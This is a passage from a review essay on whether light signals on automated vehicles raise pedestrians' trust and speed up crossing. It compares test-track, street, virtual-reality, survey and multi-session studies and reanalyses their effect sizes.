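In Braunschweig, people started crossing about a second sooner when the light pulsed to show the vehicle's intent. They set off an average of 1.52 seconds after braking began, compared with 2.50 seconds when the light was off. A steady light, which showed the vehicle's status, did not make them start sooner (2.66 seconds on average). Unlike the green light in Alcalá, the pulse helped with both kinds of braking.

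Lau and colleagues also report that people set off sooner when the van braked late. Most of this difference arises because they measured the delay from the start of braking, which came 0.9 seconds later in those approaches. People set off about two seconds after the light began to pulse whether the van braked early or late, so they seem to have been responding mainly to the light.

By a rough calculation from the published braking rates, the average participant stepped out when the van had slowed to about 11 km/h with the light off, and when it was still travelling at 18 or 19 km/h with the light pulsing, whether it braked early or late. Seven people stepped out in a late approach before the van had begun to brake, so they can only have been relying on the light.

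Several features of the experiment favoured the light. The researchers had explained the light, run practice approaches, and told participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van intended to give way. This made the task closer to a reaction test than an ordinary crossing. Participants wore ear muffs, so they could not hear the electric van slowing. The van also drove past without stopping in two of the eight approaches, always with the light off, so people could have learned that an unlit van was less certain to stop. That cannot explain the whole effect, because a van with a steady light also stopped every time, yet people waited as long for it as for the unlit van.

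This was the only one of the four studies with signals in which participants explicitly rated trust. They rated the statement "I trust the vehicle's behavior" from 1 to 7. The average was 5.53 with the pulse, 4.74 with the steady light and about 5.07 with no light. The pulse scored significantly higher than the steady light but not significantly higher than no light. According to the paper's abstract, however, people found the pulsing light more trustworthy than both the steady light and no light. The pulse did raise felt safety during the crossing, from 5.21 with no light to 6.01.

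People rated the van's behaviour as less reassuring with the steady light than with no light. Lau and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to expect a pulse and were unsettled when the light stayed steady. If so, a status message may be worse than no message on a vehicle that people know can also display its intent.

Early braking by itself did not increase trust. With the light off, there was no real difference between average trust for early braking (5.14) and late braking (5.00). With the pulse, the difference was significant (5.84 and 5.23). In the Alcalá study, gentler braking also increased confidence only when the light was on. One possible reason is that early braking is hard to notice, and a light can show that a slight loss of speed is deliberate. Lau and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study in which Fuest and colleagues found that pedestrians preferred a car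 to brake early but took longer to recognise what it was doing.

An earlier real-car experiment by Faas and colleagues had a different result. Lau and colleagues report that its participants trusted the car more when it had a signal but did not set off significantly earlier.

### Two studies of the signal alone

Two further experiments compared signals but did not deliberately vary the braking. They can show whether a signal adds something to one way of braking, but not whether braking differently would have made the signal unnecessary.

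In *Go Ahead, Please!*, Loew, Graefe and colleagues (2022) hid the purpose of their study by telling the 30 participants, mostly students, that they were testing satellite tracking on a smartphone. The participants followed a circuit on the grounds of the Technical University of Munich, among other vehicles and pedestrians. Each met a BMW with a hidden driver 12 times, and it always approached at 20 km/h and stopped. Each time, it displayed either nothing, a pulsing light band to signal that it was giving way, a short section of light that followed the pedestrian to show that the car was aware of them, or the pulsing band together with a lamp aimed at the pedestrian.

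With the pulsing band, people began to cross an average of 1.41 seconds after the car started braking, compared with 2.30 seconds with no signal. The band and lamp together averaged 1.54 seconds, which was also significantly faster than no signal. The awareness light averaged 1.71 seconds, which was not reliably faster. The intent message saved almost as much time as in Braunschweig, although nobody had explained the lights. Participants could still have learned what the lights meant, because they encountered each version three times.

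However, the published distances make this result hard to interpret. The car began braking 7 metres from the participant and stopped at 4 metres. From 20 km/h, that takes only about 1.1 seconds, so the average participant must have set off after the car had already stopped, whatever it displayed. In that case the light shortened people's hesitation in front of a stationary car and did little to help them judge whether it would stop. (The same figures imply very hard braking, which is surprising in a car that was slowing by energy recovery, so one of them may be wrong.)

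Loew and colleagues asked people about acceptance and how safe they felt, but not about trust. The ratings were high, but as in Nottingham, nobody rated the car without a signal. In interviews, 21 of 29 people said they had always felt well enough informed about what the car would do next. Sixteen mentioned its braking as a reason, and 11 mentioned the signal.

University of Leeds researchers found no effect of a similar light in *Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs* (Horn, Madigan and colleagues, 2023). They tested a self-driving Jeep on a Fiat test track in Italy with 24 employees of Fiat's research centre who had no expertise in automated driving. (The abstract gives the number as 20, and two people's video was missing.) Participants stood at the side of the track and stepped forward when the car was roughly 10, 15 or 20 metres away. In one task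 they raised an arm as soon as they felt safe to cross, and in another as soon as they noticed the car slowing.

The light band was off, pulsing across its full width to show that the car was giving way, or lit in a short section that followed the pedestrian. Neither light changed how soon people raised an arm in either task, how safe they felt, or how confident they were in their decision. The researchers did not ask about trust in the car, and the raised arm shows only an intention to cross.

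This is weak evidence that signals are useless, because the participants hardly needed help. They rated their safety at about 9 out of 10 with no light at all, even when the car was only 10 metres away. The car never exceeded about 13 km/h, so it needed more than five seconds to travel 20 metres. When participants stepped forward at that distance, most raised an arm before the car had begun to brake, so they were relying on the gap rather than on the braking or the light.

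Participants also misread the message. Horn and colleagues deliberately did not explain the lights, and 13 of the 24 participants thought the full-width pulse meant the car had detected them. Only five thought it meant the car was braking, and four thought it meant it was safe to cross. So for most of the group, the study tested an awareness message, which had not reliably sped up crossing in Munich either.

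### Where the vehicle stops

In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and the Technical University of Berlin drove an automated shuttle towards pedestrians on a campus in Chemnitz, varying its braking profile and how far from them it stopped. A press release, idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), reports that both substantially influenced how people perceived the encounter. In a companion study, which also compared automated, manual and remote driving, people felt slightly less safe and comfortable as the shuttle's speed rose.

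These results are preliminary. The release gives no sample size or figures, does not identify the best stopping distance, and mentions neither a trust measure nor an external signal. If the finding about stopping position holds, the studies of signals have a gap. The two crossed experiments and the one in Munich each used a single stopping point, so none of them tested whether a car that stopped farther back could reassure people as well as a light does.

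### Is good braking enough?

Some researchers think that a vehicle that brakes well does not need a signal, and that engineers should work on the braking instead. Rothenbücher and colleagues leaned this way after their Stanford study. Pedestrians have read the movement of cars all their lives, so they need not learn a new code. Everyone at the kerb can see the same car slowing, and a failed lamp or software error cannot make it appear to slow when it is not. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) adds that early braking could convey a vehicle's intention to give way, while late and abrupt braking reduced trust in the technology.

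Those who favour signals reply that movement can be ambiguous, especially at low speed, at short range or where priority is unclear.

Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, combined light signals with different kinds of braking on a real car. Participants indicated how willing they were to cross but did not actually cross. Signals helped most when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough for people to doubt that it would stop. When the signal conflicted with the car's movement, people relied on the movement.

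In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, 24 participants said they had relied mainly on the vehicle's signals, nearly all of them on the visual one. Only three said they had relied solely on the vehicle's movement. People at Duke University and in Nottingham reported the opposite. People who cannot hear a car slowing may make more use of a light.

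The experiments suggest that a signal helps even when the vehicle slows down properly. In Alcalá, Braunschweig and Munich, people crossed earlier when a braking vehicle also displayed its intent, and in Alcalá and Braunschweig they also felt safer or more confident. But good braking was enough for people to cross without a signal, and in Alcalá a signal did not make up for harder braking. The results favour using both, with braking the more important.

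Low speed alone does not make a signal useful. The Jeep in Italy was the slowest of the four vehicles, and its light had no effect on people who were in no doubt about crossing. Dey and colleagues found that a signal's usefulness depends on whether the pedestrian is uncertain. The argument about unclear priority remains largely untested with real vehicles. The pulse worked well in Braunschweig, where the van had priority, but the green light also had some effect at the zebra crossing in Alcalá, where pedestrians had priority. None of the four studies compared the two situations with the same car and the same light.

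The evidence is weaker for trust than for crossing times. Confidence that the car would stop rose in Alcalá, but in Braunschweig the gain in trust over an unlit van was less than half a point on a seven-point scale and could have been chance. Crossing earlier is also not necessarily safer. The people in Braunschweig who stepped out a second earlier did so while the van was moving more than 50% faster than the unlit van was when people stepped out, which leaves less room for error if the light is wrong.

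## Why do simulator and questionnaire studies report clearer gains in trust?

The small gain in trust on the Braunschweig test track could have been due to chance. In virtual reality, *eHMI for All* found a gain of 0.75 points on a five-point scale, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a 2025 online survey, three-quarters of respondents reported more trust when the vehicle had a signal.

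The street studies in Nottingham, Vienna and Stanford did not compare trust in a vehicle with and without a signal, which explains part of this contrast. Indoor experiments also direct people's attention to the signal and make its absence obvious, which probably enlarges its effect.

### A gain of 0.75 points

The 40 participants in *eHMI for All* were 21 to 30 years old, and 30 of them were students. Each went through 18 virtual scenes lasting under half a minute on average. They crossed a road on foot in six scenes, rode a stationary bicycle in six, and drove with a steering wheel and pedals in six. In half the scenes, the automated car had a cyan light band that blinked to show it was giving way.

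After each scene, participants rated the statements "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system" from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.72 with the light and 2.97 without it. These averages combine all three roles, but the effect of the light did not differ significantly between them, so the gain for pedestrians was probably similar.

The size of the 0.75-point gain can be judged against how widely the ratings varied. The standard deviations were 1.05 with the light and 1.02 without it, which combine to √((1.05² + 1.02²) / 2), or about 1.04. The gain is therefore 0.75 / 1.04, or about 0.72 standard deviations, which is between a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8) by the usual rules of thumb.

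The paper reports two other effect sizes for the same result, and they give different impressions:

| Measure | Value | What it describes | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised difference (calculated above) | 0.72 | The gain relative to the spread of all ratings | Medium to large |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.41 | How often a rating with the light is higher than one without it | Medium |
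| Partial eta squared | 0.51 | The gain relative to how unevenly the light affected different people | Very large |

A rank-biserial correlation of 0.41 means that if we drew one rating from each set at random, the rating with the light would be higher about 70 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This agrees well with the standardised difference.

Partial eta squared looks much larger because it leaves out the differences between people. Suppose one participant's trust rises from 1.5 to 2.25 and another's from 4 to 4.75. The standardised difference is modest because the gap between the two people is much wider than the gain. But both gained 0.75, and if everyone did, partial eta squared would reach its maximum of 1. Here, the test statistic gives a partial eta squared of 40.96 / (40.96 + 39), or 0.51. Anything above 0.14 usually counts as large.

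So the light made a moderate difference to trust, and it did so fairly consistently. A rough conversion of the same test statistic suggests that about five in six participants trusted the system more with the light. (The researchers ran the test on ranks instead of the ratings themselves, so this is only approximate.)

Although trust rose, the light had no significant effect on how long pedestrians waited or how long the whole crossing took. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner when the car had the light, but cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer. One reason the light did not speed up pedestrians may be that it began blinking only once the car had stopped, which some participants complained was too late. Pedestrians could already see by then that the car was giving way, so the light probably reassured them more than it informed them.

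### What 153 people said they would do

*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) is based on a survey of 153 people and used no simulator. Respondents watched a two-minute video about fully automated vehicles, then read a description of one approaching a zebra crossing without traffic lights and chose what they would do. The survey then introduced a signal that combined text, a pedestrian symbol, a speedometer, a label and a loudspeaker. Respondents read the same scenario with the signal added and compared the vehicles with and without it.

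With the signal, 115 people (75 per cent) reported more trust in the vehicle, 8 (5 per cent) about the same, and 30 (20 per cent) less. These figures do not show how much anyone's trust changed. A slight increase counts the same as a change from fear to complete confidence.

The procedure may explain why very few people chose "about the same". Everyone first met the vehicle without the signal, then read about a device meant to solve the problem and had to say what difference it made. In the Vienna interviews, where people had walked in front of a shuttle, nearly half reported no change in how safe they felt.

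The procedure encouraged respondents to report more trust, so it is less likely to explain why 20 per cent lost trust. One reason may be that many respondents found the design cluttered. An average score would have hidden the group that lost trust.

In the survey by Marcus and colleagues, more respondents preferred a vehicle with the signal than said the signal increased their trust. Among the 134 who preferred it, there were at least 19 for whom the signal had not increased trust.

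The number who said they would cross immediately rose from 1 to 13, while the number who would wait for the vehicle to stop before crossing in front of it fell from 63 to 46. The researchers found a significant link between the signal and these choices, but their test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different people. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour from a written description rather than judging an approaching car.

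### When a signal helps less indoors

Some simulator studies have found small gains or none. *Virtual Reality Study on Pedestrians’ Perceived Trust in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Ilic, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) compared crossings with and without traffic lights at a virtual urban junction. Overall, trust averaged 4.9 when the vehicle signalled its intent and 4.6 when it did not. Without traffic lights, the vehicle's signal raised trust from 4.4 to 5.1. With traffic lights, trust was slightly lower with the signal (4.7) than without it (4.8).

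Ilic and colleagues suggest that people had too many visual aids to follow, not always in the same field of view. The traffic lights may also have already established who should go first, leaving the vehicle's signal little to add. Simulator researchers often choose scenes where priority is unclear. *eHMI for All*, for example, tested only encounters in which the car gave way, on the grounds that these were the most ambiguous. Priority was clear at most of the Nottingham crossings, so a smaller effect there would be unsurprising even if the simulator were perfectly realistic.

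Adding a second lane creates a different problem. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 45 people aged 20 to 28 to cross a virtual road with automated cars approaching in two lanes. The researchers chose scenes in which cars in one lane gave way and cars in the other did not. The cars displayed advice ("walk" or "stop"), a description of their own motion ("braking" or "driving"), or nothing.

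| Cars with a signal | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6 s (advice), 8.9 s (motion) |
| Far lane only | 9.1 s (advice), 9.5 s (motion) |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s, depending on the combination |

A signal in one lane shortened the wait, but signals in both lanes made it longer than it was with no signals. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of reading several displays. The longer wait may also have been sensible, since one lane of cars was not going to stop.

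The shorter waits were not always safe. The researchers counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at and waiting for the cars that were not giving way. This happened mainly when cars in the other lane truthfully displayed that they were giving way. Messages that gave advice misled people more often than messages that described the car's motion. The researchers asked about trust only once, after all the scenes, so the study cannot show whether any display raised it.

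*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that displaying a car's intent reduced pedestrians' attention to the surrounding traffic. The 32 participants crossed a virtual road with an automated car in the near lane and an ordinary car in the far one. When the automated car gave way, a "WALK" sign, which appeared once the car was within 25 metres, raised felt safety from 6.44 to 7.47 out of 10. But participants' ratings of their own attention to the surrounding traffic fell from 7.31 to 6.25. When the automated car did not give way and displayed "DON'T WALK", participants again felt safer and paid less attention, and their time margin to the ordinary car tended to be smaller.

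A second version of the sign appeared only when software classified the car and the pedestrian as both hesitating or both about to go. Pedestrians felt slightly safer still with this version (7.66 when the car gave way), and their attention to the traffic recovered to 7.00. This suggests that showing a signal only when people need it can keep it from distracting them.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that pedestrians differed in how much they benefited from the fixed sign. One participant, for instance, saw it, stopped and looked at the car for almost four seconds before crossing. The group figures offer little support for this conclusion, because the time people took to start crossing varied about as much without a sign (a standard deviation of 2.45 seconds) as with the fixed one (2.52 seconds). The survey is better evidence that a signal does not suit everyone, because a fifth of respondents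 lost trust.

### Why the gain may shrink outdoors

Simulator participants usually know to look for a signal. Ye and colleagues told people to pay attention to any information on the roof, windscreen or sides of the cars, and showed them the displays in practice trials. In Nottingham, by contrast, only about 40 per cent of the respondents who had waited to cross noticed the display in time.

If a signal raises trust by 0.75 points in people who notice it and has no effect on anyone else, and 40 per cent of people notice it, the average gain across everyone is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 points. That is about 0.29 standard deviations if ratings are as spread out as in *eHMI for All*.

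Such a small effect is hard to detect. Suppose researchers survey different pedestrians on days with and without the signal. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, they would need about 30 people in each group to detect the full gain, but nearly 190 to detect the diluted one. The largest groups in the Nottingham survey had 23 people. A street study of that size would probably find no significant gain even if the signal worked as well as in the simulator on everyone who saw it.

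Participants in a simulator also compare conditions side by side, whereas a passer-by usually meets only one version of a car. *eHMI for All* made the contrast especially clear in its written instructions. Before each scene without a signal, participants read that "the automated vehicles will not communicate with you through an additional display". Before each scene with one, they read that the LED strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. (The paper's method section says that nobody explained the signal's meaning, but its appendix prints these instructions.) Participants could easily work out which condition was supposed to be better. They may also have rated the car without a signal lower because it lacked a feature they had just learned cars could have.

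The starting levels fit this explanation, since people who already trust a vehicle have less room to trust it more. In the simulator, trust without the light was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. In Braunschweig, people rated their trust in the unlit van at about 5.07 out of 7, roughly two-thirds of the way up the scale. The simulator participants reached that relative level only with the light on. The comparison is loose because the questions and scales differed.

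Nobody in a simulator can be hurt, and the pedestrians in *eHMI for All* had even less to fear because they knew from the instructions that one of the vehicles would stop. This could increase or reduce the reported gains in trust. People may readily say they trust a light when being wrong can't hurt them, but they may also value reassurance more when a real car is coming towards them.

Distraction is a less convincing explanation so far. *eHMI for All* added bystanders to some scenes and a crossing cyclist or pedestrians to others, but these additions did not significantly change the light's effect on trust. However, participants knew what to look for, and a few extra figures distract less than a busy street.

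### One experiment in three settings

Simulator studies and street studies differ in their participants, signals and questions as well as their settings. *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles* (Barendse, 2019), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, avoided this problem by repeating one experiment with the same 28 people in three settings. The participants stood beside a real road in Delft that the researchers had closed to other traffic, watched 360-degree video of the same place through a headset, and saw an animated copy of it in virtual reality.

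A Toyota Prius with a large LED display on the front approached at 30 km/h. The display either stayed blank or used one of two pairs of messages, "walk" and "wait" or "brake" and "drive". The car stopped in half the approaches. When the car was going to stop, the message changed 50 metres away, about three seconds before braking began, so it gave people information they could not yet get from the car's movement.

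Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. They also rated each display for usefulness and satisfaction on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives average results for the blank display and the two kinds of message.

| | Real road | 360° video | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, blank | −0.81 | −0.71 | −0.65 |
| Usefulness, walk/wait | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
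| Usefulness, brake/drive | 1.13 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Satisfaction, blank | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Satisfaction, walk/wait | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Satisfaction, brake/drive | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Share of a stopping car's approach that felt safe, blank | 50% | 53% | 49% |
| The same, walk/wait | 65% | 68% | 58% |
| Distance at which people first stopped feeling safe when the car did not stop, blank | 49.3 m | 42.2 m | 35.5 m |
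| The same, walk/wait | 55.9 m | 45.7 m | 41.3 m |

The gain in ratings was no smaller on a real road than in virtual reality. In Barendse's study, the walk/wait message raised usefulness ratings by 1.81 points on the road and 1.61 points in virtual reality, a difference that was not significant. The message also increased the share of the vehicle's approach during which participants felt safe, by about 15 percentage points on the road and 9 in virtual reality, but this difference was not significant either.

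People were more cautious on the real road. When the car did not stop and its display was blank, they no longer felt safe once it was within 49 metres, compared with 36 metres in virtual reality. The message made them stop feeling safe earlier in all three settings, by a similar amount outdoors and in virtual reality. Researchers would say the simulator had relative validity, because it showed which display had more effect, but not absolute validity, because it did not reproduce the distances at which people felt safe.

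Other measures agreed less well across settings. When the car stopped, the walk/wait message reduced the number of times people changed their minds by about 2.1 on video, 0.9 on the real road and 0.2 in virtual reality. The size of this effect differed significantly between settings, with a larger reduction on video than on the real road and almost none in virtual reality.

The Delft results suggest that the experimental procedure affects reported trust more than the use of a virtual street does. The road test kept nearly all the conditions that favour a signal in indoor studies. Participants knew they were judging displays, had nothing else to watch, and saw every version in turn. The blank condition was not a neutral baseline either, because the unlit board was still on the front of the car. One participant said the board had "created the feeling of distrust" because you could not be sure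 whether it would show something.

This is indirect evidence about trust, however, because Barendse measured trust in automation only as a background trait and did not ask how each display changed it. The ratings of usefulness and satisfaction are closer to measures of liking. Participants also did the crossing task on the real road first and may have carried their opinions of the displays into the later settings, which would make the ratings more similar across settings. Practice could also explain some of their boldness in virtual reality. The researchers had forbidden them to step into the road, so they were hardly more exposed to harm outdoors than in the laboratory. All 28 participants were students, and a group that small cannot rule out modest differences.

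Simulators are still useful for studies that would be unsafe on a real road. In another Delft master's thesis, Kaleefathullah studied how people misuse a vehicle that has an external signal.

### What the reviews conclude

*Where to Look?* (2025), a scoping review of external signals and pedestrian safety, reports that pedestrians understand text displays best and notice and react to light bars fastest, but neither finding is a measure of trust. People may trust a design more when they understand it well, as the poor ratings for Nottingham's moving light suggest, but the review's main conclusions do not quantify any gain in trust.

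The literature review in *eHMI for All* describes the effects of signals on trust and clarity as mainly positive, but adds that most experiments involve one pedestrian and one automated vehicle. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), which covers work from 2014 to 2022, identifies problems that arise with more vehicles and with more pedestrians. The longer waits on the two-lane virtual road are an example of a problem that arises with more vehicles. The many favourable studies are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests if most of them test the same simple encounter.

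A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate, would have to deal with this bias and with the different ways of measuring trust. Ratings of two statements, ratings of one statement, and choices between "more" and "less" are not on the same scale. Effect sizes would also need careful conversion. Applying the standard formula for separate groups of people to the partial eta squared of 0.51 would produce a standardised difference of about 2, nearly three times the 0.72 calculated from the ratings.

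## Does the effect last as people get used to the signal?

Most of the results so far come from people who first saw the signal on the day of the study. This can exaggerate the signal's effect, because people look at anything new and may view it favourably. For example, the cartoon face made people in Nottingham curious, but someone who passed the car every morning would probably lose that curiosity.

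A first encounter can also understate the effect, because people have to learn what an abstract signal such as Nottingham's moving light means.

Seeing the signal repeatedly can change three things. Pedestrians may come to understand the signal, and they may come to trust it, believing it when it lights up. They may also come to trust the vehicle itself, so that they no longer need the signal and cross just as readily when it is off. A single trust score does not distinguish between these changes.

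### Three sessions in front of a real car

*Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles* (Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, 2022) describes a study at the Technical University of Darmstadt that recruited 21 people aged 21 to 26 for three sessions within five days. The analysis covered 17 of them, because three had discovered the hidden driver and one dropped out.

The car approached at 20 km/h and either drove past or stopped about a metre from the participant. In every session, participants first met it four times with a visible driver and no light, then 20 times as a driverless car with a light band on the roof. For one group, the band showed only a steady status light. For the other, it also lit up at the point nearest the participant (an awareness message), and that part pulsed when the car was going to stop (an intent message).

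As in the Delft thesis, participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The table gives the share of a stopping car's approach, from 40 metres to 2 metres away, during which they held the button down.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless, status only (7 people) | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| Driverless, status, awareness and intent (10 people) | 81% | 83% | 84% |
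| Visible driver, no light (all 17) | 70% | 80% | 84% |

The only significant change between sessions was a 14-point rise for the car with a visible driver. People already know how to cross in front of such a car, so most of the rise probably came from getting used to the task and to a car that stops a metre away. In the first session, people felt safe for significantly longer in front of the driverless car, but this difference had disappeared by the second. Joisten and colleagues suggest the initial difference arose because participants always met the car with a driver first.

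The researchers nevertheless conclude, from a graph of the last ten metres, that experience makes the fuller signal more reassuring at close range. By the third session, everyone in the group with the intent message felt safe over that distance on every approach, while some people in the status-only group still let go of the button when the car was about five metres away. An improvement over such a short stretch could easily go unnoticed in the overall score, since a rise from 85 to 100 per cent between 10 and 2 metres would add only about three points. But the researchers did not run a statistical test on the close-range difference, and the groups were very small.

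People stayed cautious as they gained experience with the signal. When the car drove past without stopping, nobody felt safe within ten metres of it in any session, whichever light it showed.

The study cannot show whether people learn a signal's meaning from experience, because every session began with training on the light. It also included no question about trust and no driverless car without a light.

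### Trust over a week

Before the Darmstadt experiment, only Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020), in *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent for Self-Driving Vehicle*, had studied pedestrians' responses to these signals over several sessions. According to Joisten and colleagues, over the three sessions participants decided faster, became more confident about crossing and felt safer. Practice at judging videos could explain some of this improvement, just as practice probably did for the car with a visible driver in Darmstadt.

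Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, accounted for practice by including crossings without the signal on every day of the study. Their 24 German participants (average age 26) wore a headset and crossed a virtual road four times a day on three days within a week. In half the crossings, the automated cars had a cyan light bar on the bumper that pulsed when they were going to stop. Ordinary cars were also mixed in with the automated ones in half the crossings.

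In the table, the first two columns of figures average all three days, and the last two average crossings with and without the signal.

| | No signal | Signal | First day | Third day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.27 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Understanding (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.16 | 3.74 | 4.11 |
| Felt safety (−3 to 3) | 1.97 | 2.21 | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| Mental effort (1 to 20) | 5.78 | 5.23 | 6.17 | 4.54 |

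The study found no sign that the signal's effect on trust grew or faded during the week, although 24 people are too few to rule out a modest change. The signal raised trust, but experience did not clearly do so. The paper's abstract says that repeated encounters with signalling cars increased trust, while the detailed results show no significant change from one day to the next. Experience did make people feel safer, and three days of it raised felt safety by more than twice as much as the signal did.

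The gain in trust was 0.29 points. *eHMI for All* measured trust with the same two statements and found a larger gain, 0.75 points, among people who trusted the unlit car much less to begin with.

The ratings and timings suggest that participants came to rely on the light signal more as they got used to it. Over the three days, they gave communication more weight in their decisions to cross. They also began to wait longer at the kerb when the cars had the signal, and less long when they did not. They had probably learned to wait for the pulse before stepping out, which would have slowed them down. Whole crossings took 20.3 seconds on average with the signal and 18.5 without it. Some participants nevertheless said they had stopped needing the light. One had paid attention to it at first but later found that it was "no longer decisive", and another expected that people would soon trust the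 cars without it.

Colley and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 13 Germans and 15 Americans, who used a mouse and keyboard to cross. The signal raised trust from 3.35 to 3.68. This effect did not differ significantly between the two countries, though a real difference could have gone undetected in groups this small. The German participants initially found crossing more demanding with the signal than without it, but the difference had almost disappeared by the third day, as one would expect if people had to work out an unfamiliar signal. The Americans found crossing easier with the signal from the start.

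Online participants in both countries also collided with cars more often when the cars had the signal, while participants in the headset study collided slightly less often with it. The online result is hard to interpret because people steered with a keyboard and a few stood in the road for very long periods, which suggests they were struggling with the controls or not taking the task seriously.

### A familiar signal and a new one

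A week is a short time to get used to a signal. Researchers at the University of Leeds instead tested one that British pedestrians already knew. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) compared headlights that flashed three times with a cyan light band that pulsed slowly around the windscreen. Many British drivers flash their headlights to give way, although the Highway Code advises against it, and people generally understand what the flash means.

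Thirty participants stood beside a virtual one-lane road with a queue at a red light to their left. Two cars approached from the right at 30 mph, three seconds apart. The first drove past to join the queue. The second began to slow as the first passed, and participants could cross between them. In 80 per cent of trials the second car was stopping for the pedestrian, and in the rest it was only slowing to join the queue. Its signal came on in both cases, and the researchers did not explain what it meant.

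Many people stepped out immediately, when the car was still about 40 metres away, and others waited until it had almost stopped. Signals could make the most difference between those two points, when it was unclear why the car was braking. The table shows how often people started crossing during that part of the approach.

| | No signal | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopping for the pedestrian | 21% | 21% | 34% |
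| Car slowing for the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart without help, since they set off about twice as often when the car was stopping for them. The new light band made no significant difference. The headlights made people set off more often whether or not the car was going to stop for them.

Fourteen trials ended in a collision, all with a car that was slowing for the queue, and 11 of these were with flashing headlights. That is about 6 per cent of the trials in which a car with flashing headlights slowed for the queue, compared with less than 1 per cent for the other two conditions combined. Only five people had all 14 collisions. (The researchers had already left out a participant who was hit in 17 of the 18 trials of this kind.)

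Familiarity may not be the only reason, because flashing headlights are also visible from farther away than the band. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of familiarity and visibility. Lee and colleagues point to their earlier work, in which people did not start crossing when the band first became visible. In another earlier study, people who had time to consider the two signals rated them similarly as ways of conveying "I am giving way" (3.93 out of 5 for the band and 4.18 for the headlights). Evidently, people can match a new light to its message in a questionnaire but still not use it when deciding whether to cross.

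Participants relied on the signals less as the trials went on and they learned that a signal meant only that the car was braking. When the car was stopping for them, over time they tended to wait longer before setting off if it had a signal, and shorter if it had none. When it was slowing for the queue, about half still crossed, but they set off sooner after the gap opened, which was safer. Nine of the 11 collisions with flashing headlights happened the first or second time a participant met a car that was flashing its headlights but not stopping for them.

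Drivers seem to learn in the same way over years. Lee and colleagues cite research in which British drivers relied heavily on other drivers' indicators, while drivers in Malaysia, where indicators are less reliable, paid more attention to how the vehicle moved. Getting used to a signal therefore raises or lowers trust to better match how reliable the signal has been, although an unreliable signal could get someone killed before they learn not to trust it.

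A message can be accurate and still teach people the wrong thing. In a video experiment, *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), participants repeatedly took a light that meant "I am braking" as a promise to give way. (When a car in that experiment failed to yield, trust also recovered more slowly than crossing behaviour did.)

### Can an explanation replace experience?

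Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, tested this in an underground car park in Japan, using the "ugokimasen" message that people might mistake for a breakdown. Their 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, each crossed in front of a slow-moving Toyota Prius 20 times. In the first five crossings, a visible driver waved them across. In the next five, the car had no visible driver and no display, and in the last ten it had the display. Halfway through those ten, the researchers explained in writing when the message appeared and what it meant, gave a demonstration and answered questions.

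After each crossing, participants rated six aspects of the encounter from 1 to 5. The table shows how many standard deviations the ratings improved by, first when the researchers added the display and then when they explained it.

| | Adding the display | Explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the car's intention | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Predicting its behaviour | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Sense of danger | 0.56 | 0.33 |
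| Relief | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Trust in the car | 0.69 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Hesitation | 0.65 | 0.16 (not significant) |

The explanation helped people understand and predict the car, but it did not significantly raise their trust or reduce their hesitation. Before the explanation, people trusted the car with a human driver significantly more than the driverless one with the display. Afterwards the difference was no longer significant, although that does not prove they trusted the two equally.

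Even the improvement in understanding may not be due to the explanation alone. Every participant went through the conditions in the same order, so by the time they received the explanation they had already crossed 15 times in front of a car that always stopped. The same problem affects the figures for adding the display.

Other evidence suggests that explaining a signal can strongly affect how people behave. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which pedestrians who were told beforehand what a new signal meant responded to it much as they did to familiar headlights, and came to trust it too much. The unexplained lights in Munich suggest that a few encounters can sometimes have as much effect as an explanation, but the misread light in Italy shows that people do not always work out the meaning for themselves.

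Holländer's doctoral thesis recommends training people in external signals, for example at driving schools or public schools. Training would help most if manufacturers agreed on the signals, since a lesson about one company's pulsing cyan light may not apply to another company's headlight signals.

### What happens to trust in a car without a signal

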